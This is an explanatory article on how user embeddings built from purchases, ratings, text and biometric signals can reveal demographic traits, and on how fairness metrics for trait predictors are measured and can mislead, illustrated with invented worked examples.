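# Bias and fairness in predicting demographic traits from user embeddings

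## How user embeddings are built and used to predict traits

A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person in a model, learned from their behaviour or language. Shops, banks, streaming services and social networks compute embeddings from purchases, payments, clicks, ratings and posts, and use them to recommend products, choose advertisements and detect fraud. A simple classifier can use the same numbers to predict traits that a person never disclosed, such as age, gender or race. These predictions are often wrong, and they can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Researchers studying bias and fairness measure these differences, look for their causes and test ways to reduce them.

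Attempts to infer who a user is predate embeddings by decades. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces them to the late 1970s and to Grundy, a program that suggested novels by assigning each reader to predefined stereotypes. Other early systems relied on forms and surveys. Many people were reluctant to give personal details (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2023, *Recent Advances in Fairness Analysis of User Profiling Approaches in E-Commerce*), and services moved to inferring profiles from what users do.

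### Building the embedding

Factorisation starts from a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. A cell holds a purchase count, a rating, or a 1 if the person bought or liked the item, and most cells are empty. The method finds a short vector u for every user and v for every item such that the product u · v (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results) is close to the value in the corresponding cell. Two people with similar rows end up with similar vectors, because the same item vectors have to reproduce both rows. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) builds embeddings this way from the purchases of 5,027 American shoppers. The paper counts each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six months, reduces the weight of very common categories, and compresses the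 counts to 128 numbers with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation technique. For film ratings, a variant called matrix completion fits the ratings that people gave and estimates the rest. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) uses the user vectors from such a model to predict gender with logistic regression and age with a linear model.

Sequence models keep the order of events, which a table of counts discards. Most now use the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The recommender SASRec learns to predict the next item in a person's history from the items before it, while BERT4Rec learns to fill in items hidden during training. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained both on film ratings and averaged the internal vectors along each user's history, which gave 256 numbers per person. Bank events carry more detail than film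 titles. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a transformer to predict a customer's next event piece by piece, including its type, the time since the previous event and the amount. The model's vector after the last event serves as the customer embedding. Burakov ends every history with an artificial "now" event, so two customers with identical payments but different periods of inactivity receive different embeddings.

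Another training task matches a person's past with the same person's future. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, worked with data from the payment service Alipay and split each user's history at a date. One network turns the earlier part into a vector, and a language model turns a written description of the later part into another. For each user i in a batch, training reduces the quantity

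−log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where s(i,j) is the similarity between user i's past and user j's future, the sum runs over all users in the batch, and τ is a learned scaling constant. The quantity falls as each past moves closer to its own future than to other people's.

Graph neural networks represent users and items as nodes in a graph, linked by clicks or purchases, rather than treating each user's history separately. Each node starts with a vector of its own features. In each layer, the network computes a new vector for the node from its current vector and those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. After two layers, a shopper's vector depends on the products the shopper bought and on the other people who bought them. Purificato and colleagues examined two such models, CatGCN and RHGN, on click and purchase data from the Chinese platforms Alibaba and JD. CatGCN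 models combinations of a user's features before message passing begins. RHGN distinguishes several kinds of nodes and links and learns how much weight to give each.

Embeddings can also come from what a person writes. The simplest method encodes each message with a language model and averages the results. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* presents an earlier approach, which derived a set of underlying factors for each person from 20 million Facebook status messages. Of the people who wrote them, 49,139 had also supplied their age, gender and answers to a personality questionnaire. Researchers now also apply text methods to data that was not written as text. In *LLM4ES*, Shestov, Zoloev and colleagues (2025) at the Russian bank Sber described card transactions in words, trained a language model to predict the next word of these descriptions, and averaged the model's internal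 vectors into one embedding per customer.

This first stage usually doesn't use demographic labels. The model learns to predict the missing rating, the next payment or the matching future, which the service already has for its users. Some models, such as CatGCN and RHGN, instead learn from labels for the trait they predict. Bank models may also use account details as inputs. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a model from the financial company Revolut, combines events with the customer's subscription plan, region and balance level.

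### From embedding to label

The second stage needs a smaller set of users whose trait the service knows, for example from a registration form or a survey. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) uses a public dataset of about 44 million transactions by 50,000 bank customers, divided in the usual way. The embedding is trained on the histories of the 20,000 customers without age labels, and the age predictor is trained and tested on the 30,000 with labels.

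Engineers then freeze the embeddings and train a small classifier on top. Researchers call it a probe when they want to test whether an embedding contains information about a trait, and a classification head when they want to use the prediction. The mathematics can be identical. In logistic regression, the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding u by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

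p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · u + b)))

A threshold, which Dou and colleagues commonly set at 0.5, turns the score into a label. Ostroukhov and colleagues report that fitting a probe typically takes a couple of minutes. They got better results on their tasks by also adjusting a small part of the main network, but that takes twelve hours to a few days and ties the adjusted network to one task.

One shopper's data shows how purchases become a predicted age. Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024), in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, published the dataset that the Amazon team used, which links each person's purchases to survey answers. In the first half of 2018, one customer in Oklahoma bought a phone case, a book on transcendental meditation, a card reader for taking payments and a stick of deodorant, among other things. These purchases become counts in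 a row that is mostly zeros, and SVD compresses the row to 128 numbers. Suppose a probe for "aged 25 to 34", trained on shoppers who gave their age, computes w · u + b = 0.49 for this customer (the figure is invented). The formula then gives p = 0.62, which exceeds 0.5, so the customer is labelled "aged 25 to 34". None of the four purchases would justify the label alone, since people of every age buy deodorant and phone cases, but the score adds up many weak associations. To choose among several age bands, a service can compute a score for each and take the highest.

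A successful probe shows that an embedding contains information about a trait, but not how the information got there. Earlier researchers trained probes on the internal vectors of a chatbot, Llama-2-Chat-13B, to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations, and reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the predictions using only counts of words and short strings of letters, with no pretrained model. Its accuracy was 0.98 for age, the same as the published probe, and 0.92 for gender, compared with the probe's 0.94. The original probes therefore cannot establish that the chatbot had formed a model of its user, although it may have.

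### From Facebook Likes to behavioural foundation models

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known early demonstration of the two-stage process. It used Facebook Likes, with which people endorse pages, products and posts, from 58,466 American volunteers recruited through a Facebook application. The researchers built a table of these users by 55,814 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked something. They used SVD to reduce the table to 100 numbers per person, or 30 for a few traits with little labelled data. From these numbers, they predicted traits with two values using logistic regression and quantities such as age using linear regression. They fitted each model on nine tenths of the users and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this so that each tenth was used for testing once.

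Kosinski and colleagues measured predictions of two-valued traits by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing yields 0.5. The AUC was 0.93 for gender, 0.95 for telling African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, and 0.88 for sexual orientation among men. Predicted and actual age had a correlation of 0.75. The researchers describe the gender result as correct classification in 93% of cases, but each "case" is a pair of people, one of each gender. The share of individuals who receive the right label is a different number, which depends on the threshold. The ethnicity result is also limited because the researchers assigned ethnicity by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users, and the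 comparison of African Americans and Caucasian Americans leaves out the 13% who belonged to neither group.

The most important finding for privacy was that the predictions relied on Likes of popular and less revealing pages, such as those of Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group.

Current behavioural foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks, follow the same plan on a much larger scale. The Likes study had about 10 million user–Like pairs, while Revolut's PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion events in 26 million user records, and Dou and colleagues trained on between 100 million and 2 billion users. Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues (2026) note in *INTENT* that one such network often serves a bank's fraud detection, credit and personalisation. Burakov's stored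 embeddings supported ten predictions, each with its own logistic regression. Once a company has the embeddings, predicting one more trait takes a labelled sample and a few minutes of computing.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. Shestov and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.875 for gender and 0.659 for age group on public card data, while simple summary statistics of the same transactions reached 0.877 and 0.629. In Burakov's tests of predicting which bank products customers would take up, frozen embeddings scored slightly below 114 hand-made features (0.787 against 0.808). Revolut found large improvements over its earlier models in credit scoring, but it fine-tuned the network for that task and published only relative figures, and none of its six tasks involved predicting demographic traits.

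An operator may also no longer need labels. Kozaczuk and colleagues split each embedding into a weighted sum of habits and had a language model name the habits. An operator can then type a description such as "new parent" and receive a ranked list of users. For two life events, having a child and moving home, the people at the top of the list had reported the event 5.3 times as often as the average user. The researchers warn that this makes sensitive traits easier to infer for anyone who holds the embeddings and some example histories.

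### Counting right and wrong predictions

The label on the Oklahoma shopper may be wrong, and fairness research depends on counting such errors separately for different groups of people. The target trait is what the classifier predicts, here whether the shopper is 25 to 34 years old. The group attribute, such as gender or race, is what people are sorted by to compare error rates. A classifier's error rates can differ between groups even if the group attribute is not one of its inputs.

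The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the target trait. In the study by Berke and colleagues, 36.1% of shoppers were aged 25 to 34, about twice the 17.4% share among adults in the US census. The following table shows invented results for 1,000 shoppers with a base rate of 36%.

| | Predicted 25 to 34 | Predicted another age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 34 | 252 | 108 | 360 |
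| Another age | 128 | 512 | 640 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of people with the trait whom the predictor labels as having it, here 252 of 360, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it labels as having it, here 128 of 640, or 20%. Neither rate alone gives the probability that a label is correct, because that also depends on the base rate. In the table, 252 of the 380 people labeled "25 to 34" are in that age group. If the predictor kept both rates among 1,000 adults with the national age mix, it would give about 122 people that label correctly and 165 wrongly.

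A single table can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the 360 people in the age band are half women and half men, and the predictor finds 144 of the women and 108 of the men. Recall is then 80% for women and 60% for men, but the table shows only the combined count of 252. Sometimes the target trait and the group attribute are the same, as when a researcher asks whether a gender predictor fails more often on women than on men. The base rate of "woman" is then 100% in one group and zero in the other, so the researcher compares the share of each group that the predictor labels incorrectly.

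### Uses and harms

Advertising is the most established use of predicted traits. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system at a major Japanese bank that profiles tens of millions of customers for marketing. A language model interprets about 50,000 recurring payment patterns, which the system then matches to customers without using user embeddings. On the public Amazon data, a version of the system missed people's age by 8.8 years on average, which suggests that ten-year age bands are hard to predict. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* reports that companies also use inferred traits to personalise what they show, and that forensic investigators use them to check whether people online are who they claim to be. Researchers estimate the demographic make-up of samples where it wasn't recorded.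 Platforms estimate age to decide which users to treat as minors, and auditors use inferred group labels to test other systems for fairness.

A prediction can harm people by being wrong or by being made at all. Kosinski and colleagues recall an American retail chain that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. A correct prediction could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that would punish her for it, and a wrong one could put a woman who was not pregnant in the same danger. Better accuracy protects only the second woman. The same conflict arises between groups, because raising recall for a group that a predictor often misses makes the errors more equal but also exposes more members of that group.

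People can do little to prevent unwanted prediction, because much of the signal comes from innocuous behaviour. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* reviews a study that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that profiling customers from their purchases has the same structure as an attribute-inference attack, in which an intruder derives undisclosed facts from someone's records. They treated the choice of which traits to predict as an ethical decision to make before building anything, and left sexual orientation out of both their system and their evaluation.

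## How demographic information enters an embedding without labels

A model that has never been given anyone's age or gender can still place women and men in different parts of its embedding space. Training keeps information that helps predict what a person will buy, play or write next, and much of that information correlates with demographic traits.

### Six people and four podcasts

In an invented example of factorisation, six people choose among four podcasts, two about true crime and two about sport. Ana, Bea and Cleo are women, and Dan, Eli and Finn are men. The factorisation receives only the ones and zeros that record who chose which podcast.

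| | Crime 1 | Crime 2 | Sport 1 | Sport 2 | Position on the leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Eli | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Finn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Four of the six people follow each podcast, so the first step is to subtract the average, 2/3, from every cell. SVD then finds the direction along which the rows differ most. A direction is a set of four weights, one per podcast, whose squares add up to 1. A person's position along it is the sum of the entries in their row, each multiplied by that podcast's weight. The leading direction has the largest sum of squared positions. Here its weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so a person's position is half the difference between the number of crime and sports podcasts they follow.

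The squared positions add up to 3, out of 5⅓ for the whole table, so this direction accounts for 56% of the variation. A direction that contrasts the two crime podcasts has a sum of only 1, because it separates only Eli and Finn. All the women have positive positions and all the men negative ones, although only Ana and Dan keep to a single genre. A service that knew only Ana's and Dan's genders could set a threshold at zero and label the other four people correctly. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) describes earlier research that similarly inferred gender from ratings, using a small set of users who had disclosed theirs.

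Unless the averages are subtracted, the leading direction gives all four podcasts the same weight and measures how much a person listens, while the contrast between crime and sport comes second. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, recommend separating out such general tendencies, because some people rate everything generously and some films please almost everyone. When they factorised Netflix ratings, the first direction ran from crude comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience to more serious films with strong female leads. They interpreted the direction by looking at the films, so the result suggests a gendered pattern of taste but doesn't measure how well the direction separates male and female viewers.

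Larger embeddings contain many such patterns at once. The weighted sum of habits into which Kozaczuk and colleagues split a user embedding u can be written as

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

where each d is the average embedding of one habit, such as gardening, and each w is the share of the user's behaviour that follows it. It follows that the average embeddings of two groups will usually differ if the groups have different average shares. Because habits can outnumber the dimensions of the embedding, their directions overlap, and an engineer can't expect to find gender in one particular number and delete it.

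The same researchers used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, to test whether such habits reveal demographics. They searched the embeddings with written descriptions of 14 demographic groups. Users had reported which groups they belonged to, but the researchers did not train anything on those reports. The search ranked users significantly better than a simpler method, which compared each description with the titles of the films a person had watched and did little better than guessing. The embeddings therefore contained some demographic information.

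### Contacts, language and the body

A graph neural network can encode a trait even for a user with no listening history. Suppose that Gita joins the podcast service and follows Ana, Bea, Cleo and Dan before listening to anything. A layer that averages her contacts' positions puts her at (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.25, on the women's side of zero. This position is informative only if people tend to follow others of their own gender. A man with the same four contacts would receive the same embedding and be labeled a woman, so predictions may be wrong more often for people whose contacts mostly belong to another group. *FairLISA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work arguing that the network around a user exposes sensitive attributes, and *Encoded but Exposed* cites a study that found such leakage in graph-based recommenders.

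Language carries demographic information in its topics and its style. Writing about homework or a pension gives a clue to the writer's age. Spelling, slang and punctuation can give clues even in a message about the weather. Encoding both topic and style helps a model predict the next word, since both narrow down what the writer is likely to say. Averaging the vectors of many messages probably makes stable traits easier to detect, because one-off topics tend to cancel out while habits of style recur.

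*Encoded but Exposed* cites evidence that text embeddings can reveal sensitive attributes even when the original text is no longer available, so deleting the messages doesn't prevent this. In the paper's own experiments, which used embeddings of item descriptions from recommender systems, someone who obtained the embeddings could often identify the items. That could help them re-identify users.

Physical signals depend on the body as well as on habit. The pitch of a voice varies with the size of the vocal folds, and the accelerations a phone records during a walk vary with height and weight. Authentication systems turn such signals into embeddings to check whether the person using a device is its owner. They are trained to tell people apart, and a trait that divides the population roughly in half, such as sex, helps them do so.

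### The audit of behavioural biometrics

In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (August 2026), Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues measured how much demographic information the embeddings of 11 authentication models contain, using nine datasets of eye movements, voice, typing and touch, and gait. They assumed an intruder who can run the authentication model and has some recordings labelled with age or gender. The intruder computes embeddings for these recordings, trains a probe to predict the labels from them, and applies it to new people. For each model, the researchers trained four kinds of probe, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and reported the results of the most accurate one.

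| Signal | Datasets | People per dataset | Share of the larger gender | Accuracy of the best gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1 | 1,251 | 55% | 86–95% |
| Eye movements | 3 | 96–407 | 53–57% | 57–78% |
| Typing and touch | 3 | 100–486 | 54–61% | 61–69% |
| Gait | 2 | 53–640 | 50–57% | 50–70% |

The audit compares these accuracies with 50%, which is too low a baseline where one gender is more common. On the smallest gaze dataset, one model's probe reached 56.9%, but 57.3% of the participants were men, so labelling everyone as male would have been slightly more accurate. The same is true of three of the five gait models on the 53-person dataset. Every model revealed gender on at least one dataset, but the evidence does not show that they all did so on every dataset tested. Reporting the best of four probes may also inflate the results on small samples. The voice results are far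 too high for either problem to explain.

Two gaze models tested on the same recordings were trained with different objectives. EyeKnowYouToo uses metric learning, which places recordings of one person close together and those of different people apart. DeepEyedentification learns to pick the right person from a fixed list. Gender predictions were more accurate with EyeKnowYouToo than with DeepEyedentification on all three datasets (77.8% against 57.6%, 65.5% against 61.8%, and 65.8% against 56.9%). A plausible reason is that metric learning arranges people by similarity, and people of the same gender may move their eyes in somewhat similar ways, while picking from a list requires only boundaries between individuals. However, the models also have different network architectures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective.

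Architecture alone seems to make a large difference for gait, where accuracy on the 53-person dataset ranged from 50.2% to 70.4% depending on the model. Extra sensors had a smaller effect. Adding motion data to touch data helped two typing models recognise people better and raised the accuracy of their gender probes by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

For their main finding, Khan and colleagues applied four existing methods for hiding a trait to the finished embeddings, then measured the probe's accuracy and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. Voice embeddings contained the most gender information and lost it most easily. The best method cut the probe's accuracy from 86.1% to 52.1% for one voice model and from 94.8% to 57.0% for the other, while the equal error rate rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%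 and from 4.64% to 4.84%. For a typing model that also used motion data, another method lowered the probe's accuracy from 63.5% to 55.4% but raised the equal error rate from 12.2% to 44.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Gait data allow a cleaner comparison because the models processed recordings of the same 640 people. A probe predicted gender with similar accuracy from the FG-FCN model (70.4%) and the ACT model (67.3%), but gender was much easier to remove from FG-FCN. The most effective of the four removal methods reduced the probe's accuracy on FG-FCN to 53.5% without harming authentication, while none reduced it below 64.5% on ACT.

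Khan and colleagues attribute this to geometry. A method can remove gender and leave the rest of the embedding intact if gender lies along directions of its own, but if those directions also distinguish individuals, removing gender removes identity information too. The podcast table contains both cases. Subtracting the leading direction from every row leaves the rows for Bea, Cleo, Eli and Finn distinct from one another, but makes Ana's and Dan's identical, because they differed only along that direction.

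The explanation fits most of the results, but the researchers inferred the geometry from how well removal worked, and they recommend that future audits measure it directly. Their summary that typing embeddings resist all four methods is also too strong, because for one touch-only model, a method lowered the gender probe from 62.0% to 50.0% while the equal error rate rose by less than one percentage point.

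### Why deleting the demographic column does not help

The simplest precaution, called fairness through unawareness, is to leave age, gender and race out of the model's inputs. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) summarises the standard objection that other variables, called proxies, can encode group membership. Critics add that leaving the attributes out may make predictions less accurate for every group.

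Many weak proxies can together predict a trait well. Suppose that women and men are equally common and differ by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation in each of n independent, normally distributed signals. The best classifier then has an accuracy of Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 54% for one signal, 69% for 25, 84% for 100 and 98% for 400. Deleting one of the 100 signals lowers the accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Real signals overlap, so accuracy grows more slowly, but a purchase or browsing history can contain thousands of signals.

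Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, tested this precaution at Spotify. They trained two versions of a neural network that selects candidate podcasts for each user before another component ranks them, one with users' gender as an input and one without. The evaluation used 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States and 31,181 English-language podcasts.

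The researchers were looking for attribute association bias, meaning that the embeddings of users or items are significantly associated with a trait. A podcast has no gender, but its embedding can lie closer to those of women or men. For a podcast e, they measured this as

association(e) = average cos(e, women) − average cos(e, men)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. They added up the results for true-crime podcasts, whose listeners are more often women, and for sports podcasts, whose listeners are more often men, and compared the two totals.

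| | Trained with gender | Trained without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a gender probe on user embeddings | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy of a gender probe on podcasts in a user's history | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Women whom the history probe labelled as men | 17.9% | 11.3% |
| Men whom the history probe labelled as women | 15.7% | 23.7% |
| Gap in association between crime and sports podcasts | 612 | 481 |
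| Average gap per podcast, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Leaving gender out made a real difference to the user embeddings, but a probe could still identify the gender of more than four in five people from them. The podcast embeddings changed much less. Gender could still be predicted almost as accurately as before from the average of the vectors for three top podcasts in each person's history. The gap between crime and sports podcasts shrank by about a fifth, but so did the spread of associations across podcasts, so the gap in standard deviations hardly changed.

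The most important result for fairness is that errors shifted from women to men. The share of women labelled as men fell by more than six percentage points, and the share of men labelled as women rose by eight. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, so checking it alone would not have revealed the shift. A similar change occurred when the researchers used a probe trained on users to label podcasts. In the band starting at 60% male listeners, the share of podcasts labelled "male" fell from 71.5% to 51.6%. Beattie and colleagues suggest that the embedding may distinguish "male" from "not male" rather than treating the two genders symmetrically, but they did not test this.

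The study probably shows a strong case of the problem, because the researchers chose two genres they knew had unequal audiences, and podcast listening is highly gendered in general. They measured the embeddings but not the final recommendations, so their results cannot show how much gender affected what people were offered.

### Encoded information and used information

A successful probe shows that someone who holds the embeddings can predict a trait for people like those in the test sample. Zhang and colleagues use a more general measure, the mutual information between an embedding u and a group attribute S:

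I(u; S) = H(S) + average of log₂ D*(S | u)

Here D* is the probability that the best possible predictor gives to a person's true group, and H(S) is the uncertainty about the group before seeing the embedding, which is 1 bit for two equally large groups. In the podcast table, the best predictor always gives the true group a probability of 1, so the logarithm is zero and the embedding contains the full bit. If the best predictor could only give each person an 80% probability of being one gender and 20% of being the other, the embedding would contain 0.28 bits. A real probe may perform worse than the best possible predictor, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

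A probe's success also doesn't prove that a model built on the embedding uses the information. Suppose the podcast service's embeddings keep all the information in the table, and a probe can read everyone's gender from them. A model that predicts how many podcasts a person follows gives every podcast the same weight, so moving a person along the leading direction doesn't change the prediction. The model returns 2, 3 and 3 for the women and the same for the men.

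Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, looked for this difference in working recommenders. They used MovieLens ratings from about 6,000 people and models that hide demographic information to varying degrees, some through adversarial training. For each model, they predicted users' gender and age group first from the embeddings and then from the 40 films the model recommended. Predictions from the recommendations approached an AUC of 0.5, while predictions from the embeddings still reached about 0.6. Models whose embeddings revealed the same amount of demographic information could also differ in how much their recommendations depended on demographics. They conclude that predicting demographics from embeddings gives at best an upper limit on how much demographics influence the recommendations.

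Part of the gap may arise because traits are hard to infer from lists of films. The researchers' neural classifier missed simple patterns that they had planted in artificial data, and there may also have been differences below the top 40.

If a recommender gives two demographic groups different recommendations, that doesn't prove that an embedding encodes the trait. Vassøy and colleagues tested a recommender that has no user embeddings and offers everyone the most popular items they haven't already chosen. In some of their artificial datasets, the two groups still received different lists. Many members of one group had already chosen the items that the group preferred, so the recommender offered those items more often to the other group.

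Showing that a model uses a trait requires changing the trait and observing the result. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) does this for recommenders built on language models. It gives the model the same viewing, reading or gaming history twice, changing only a statement such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man", and records both the recommendations and the model's internal vectors. Any difference must come from the statement. However, the test shows how a model responds to a stated gender, and the model may respond differently to a gender implied only by someone's behaviour.

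An age predictor uses the age information in a user embedding by design, but it may or may not use the gender information that the embedding also encodes. A gender probe can show that the embedding encodes gender, but not whether the age predictor uses it. Comparing the predictor's errors for women and men directly measures any difference in how well it works for the two groups.

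## Measuring whether a trait predictor is fair across groups

To compare a predictor's errors between groups, an auditor needs only the true trait, predicted trait and group of each person in a test sample, not access to the embedding or the classifier. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls measures of this kind oblivious. It proves that two predictors can get identical results on every such measure for reasons that people would judge very differently.

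The measures also give conflicting results for a single predictor. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented shoppers, 180 of the 600 women and 180 of the 400 men are aged 25 to 34.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 34, labelled 25 to 34 (true positives, TP) | 144 | 108 |
| Aged 25 to 34, labelled another age (false negatives, FN) | 36 | 72 |
| Another age, labelled 25 to 34 (false positives, FP) | 84 | 44 |
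| Another age, labelled another age (true negatives, TN) | 336 | 176 |
| Total (N) | 600 | 400 |

### The measures on one table

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, worked out most of the other measures below from tables of counts like this one, using parole decisions as their example.

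| Measure | What must be equal in every group | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people who receive the label | (TP + FP) / N | 38% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN), FP / (FP + TN) | 80%, 20% | 60%, 20% |
| Accuracy equality | Share of people labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / N | 80% | 71% |
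| Treatment equality | False positives per false negative | FP / FN | 2.33 | 0.61 |
| Predictive parity | Share of "25 to 34" labels that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 71% |

The predictor satisfies statistical parity exactly and fails the other five. It finds a larger share of the women who are in the age band, but its "25 to 34" label is more reliable for men, so it doesn't favour one gender throughout. Equal opportunity measures the first difference by comparing the share of people with the trait whom the predictor found. Predictive parity measures the second by comparing the share of people given the label who have the trait.

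Calibration applies to scores rather than labels. If R is the score, Y is 1 for people who have the trait, and S is the group, it requires

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = s) = r

for every score r and every group s. Suppose the predictor gives only two scores, 66% to everyone it labels "25 to 34" and 17% to everyone else. Across the whole sample these are right, since 252 of 380 people and 108 of 620 people are in the age band. Within the groups they are wrong. At the higher score, 63% of women and 71% of men are aged 25 to 34, and at the lower score, 10% of women and 29% of men are. The scores are too high for women and too low for men, and a check on the combined sample would miss both errors. Real predictors give many different scores, so auditors usually sort people into score bands first.

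Some definitions of fairness compare individuals instead of groups, for example by requiring similar people to receive similar predictions. Berk and colleagues leave this requirement out because the result depends on the units used to measure similarity.

### Where the measures mislead

Statistical parity holds in the table because the predictor makes mistakes. In fact, 30% of women and 45% of men have the trait, so the predictor assigns it to 48 too many women and 28 too few men. A perfect predictor would fail the test by 15 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to the measure because a perfect predictor can fail it. They add that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match.

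Under the four-fifths rule, a related rule from US employment regulation, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The perfect age predictor would fail this too, with a ratio of 67%. The rule makes sense for jobs because applicants want them, but belonging to an age band is neither a reward nor a penalty.

Equal opportunity has a similar problem with traits. Hardt and colleagues designed it for decisions with one advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan or getting into college. An age predictor has no such outcome, so the result depends on which label the auditor calls positive. If "another age" is the positive label, the true positive rate is 80% for both women (336 of 420) and men (176 of 220), and the predictor passes. Equalised odds gives the same result whichever label is positive, because it compares the groups on both people with the trait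 and people without it.

Treatment equality compares the balance between two kinds of error and ignores how many errors there are. Berk and colleagues define it with counts, while Purificato and colleagues use rates in their work on user profiling:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s) / P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = s)

Here Ŷ is the predicted label. In the shopper table, this ratio is 0.20/0.20 = 1 for women and 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 for men. A third group with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 4% would also score 0.5, although the men's error rates are ten times as high. *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling* (Purificato, 2025) describes treatment equality as requiring both error rates to be the same across groups, but the accompanying formula requires only their ratio to be the same.

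Using error counts instead of error rates can also change whether a predictor is judged fair. In one of Berk and colleagues' parole examples, the false negative and false positive rates are both 40% for women and for men, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 in each group. But more of the men reoffend, so they have 400 false negatives and 200 false positives, while women have 200 of each. The ratio of counts is therefore 2 for men and 1 for women, and the predictor is unfair by that measure.

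"Overall accuracy equality" has a misleading name in the user-profiling literature. Purificato and colleagues compute

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, S = s) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s)

which is the true negative rate plus the true positive rate. The sum is 1.6 for women in the table and 1.4 for men, and it can reach 2. Accuracy weights the two rates by the number of people to whom each applies, and this sum doesn't. Suppose 10% of each of two groups have a trait. In one group the predictor finds 90% of the people with it and clears 50% of those without it, and in the other group it finds 50% and clears 90%. The sum is 1.4 in both groups, but accuracy is 54% in the first and 86% in the second. Half the sum is a standard quantity called balanced accuracy, which is useful when one class is rare, but a result reported under the name "accuracy" needs checking against its formula.

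Reporting only the size of a gap hides which group it harms. Purificato tested CatGCN and RHGN, the two graph neural networks described earlier, on predicting the gender of Alibaba shoppers in two age groups. The average absolute gap in true positive rates was similar for both models, at 0.147 for CatGCN and 0.133 for RHGN. With the signs kept, the averages were 0.139 and −0.133. The models favoured opposite age groups, so a correction designed for one would make the other worse.

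### When the prediction is itself demographic

Most fairness measures come from decisions about loans, jobs or parole, where the target is an outcome and the group is a demographic attribute. In trait prediction, the target is demographic too. If women and men in a customer base differ in age, an accurate age predictor will reproduce that difference and so violate statistical parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Statistical parity can still be useful for evaluating decisions based on the predictions. If a company uses predicted age to decide who sees a job advertisement, it can check whether women and men see the advertisement equally often, without requiring the age predictions to be inaccurate.

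The measures change more when the target trait and the group attribute are both gender. Equalised odds compares groups among people with the same true trait. People whose true gender is "woman" form only one gender group, so there is nothing to compare and every predictor passes, including one that labels everybody a man. Statistical parity has the opposite problem, because it requires the predictor to label the same share of women and men as women, which only a predictor with no information about gender can do.

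What remains is recall for each class:

P(Ŷ = woman | Y = woman) compared with P(Ŷ = man | Y = man)

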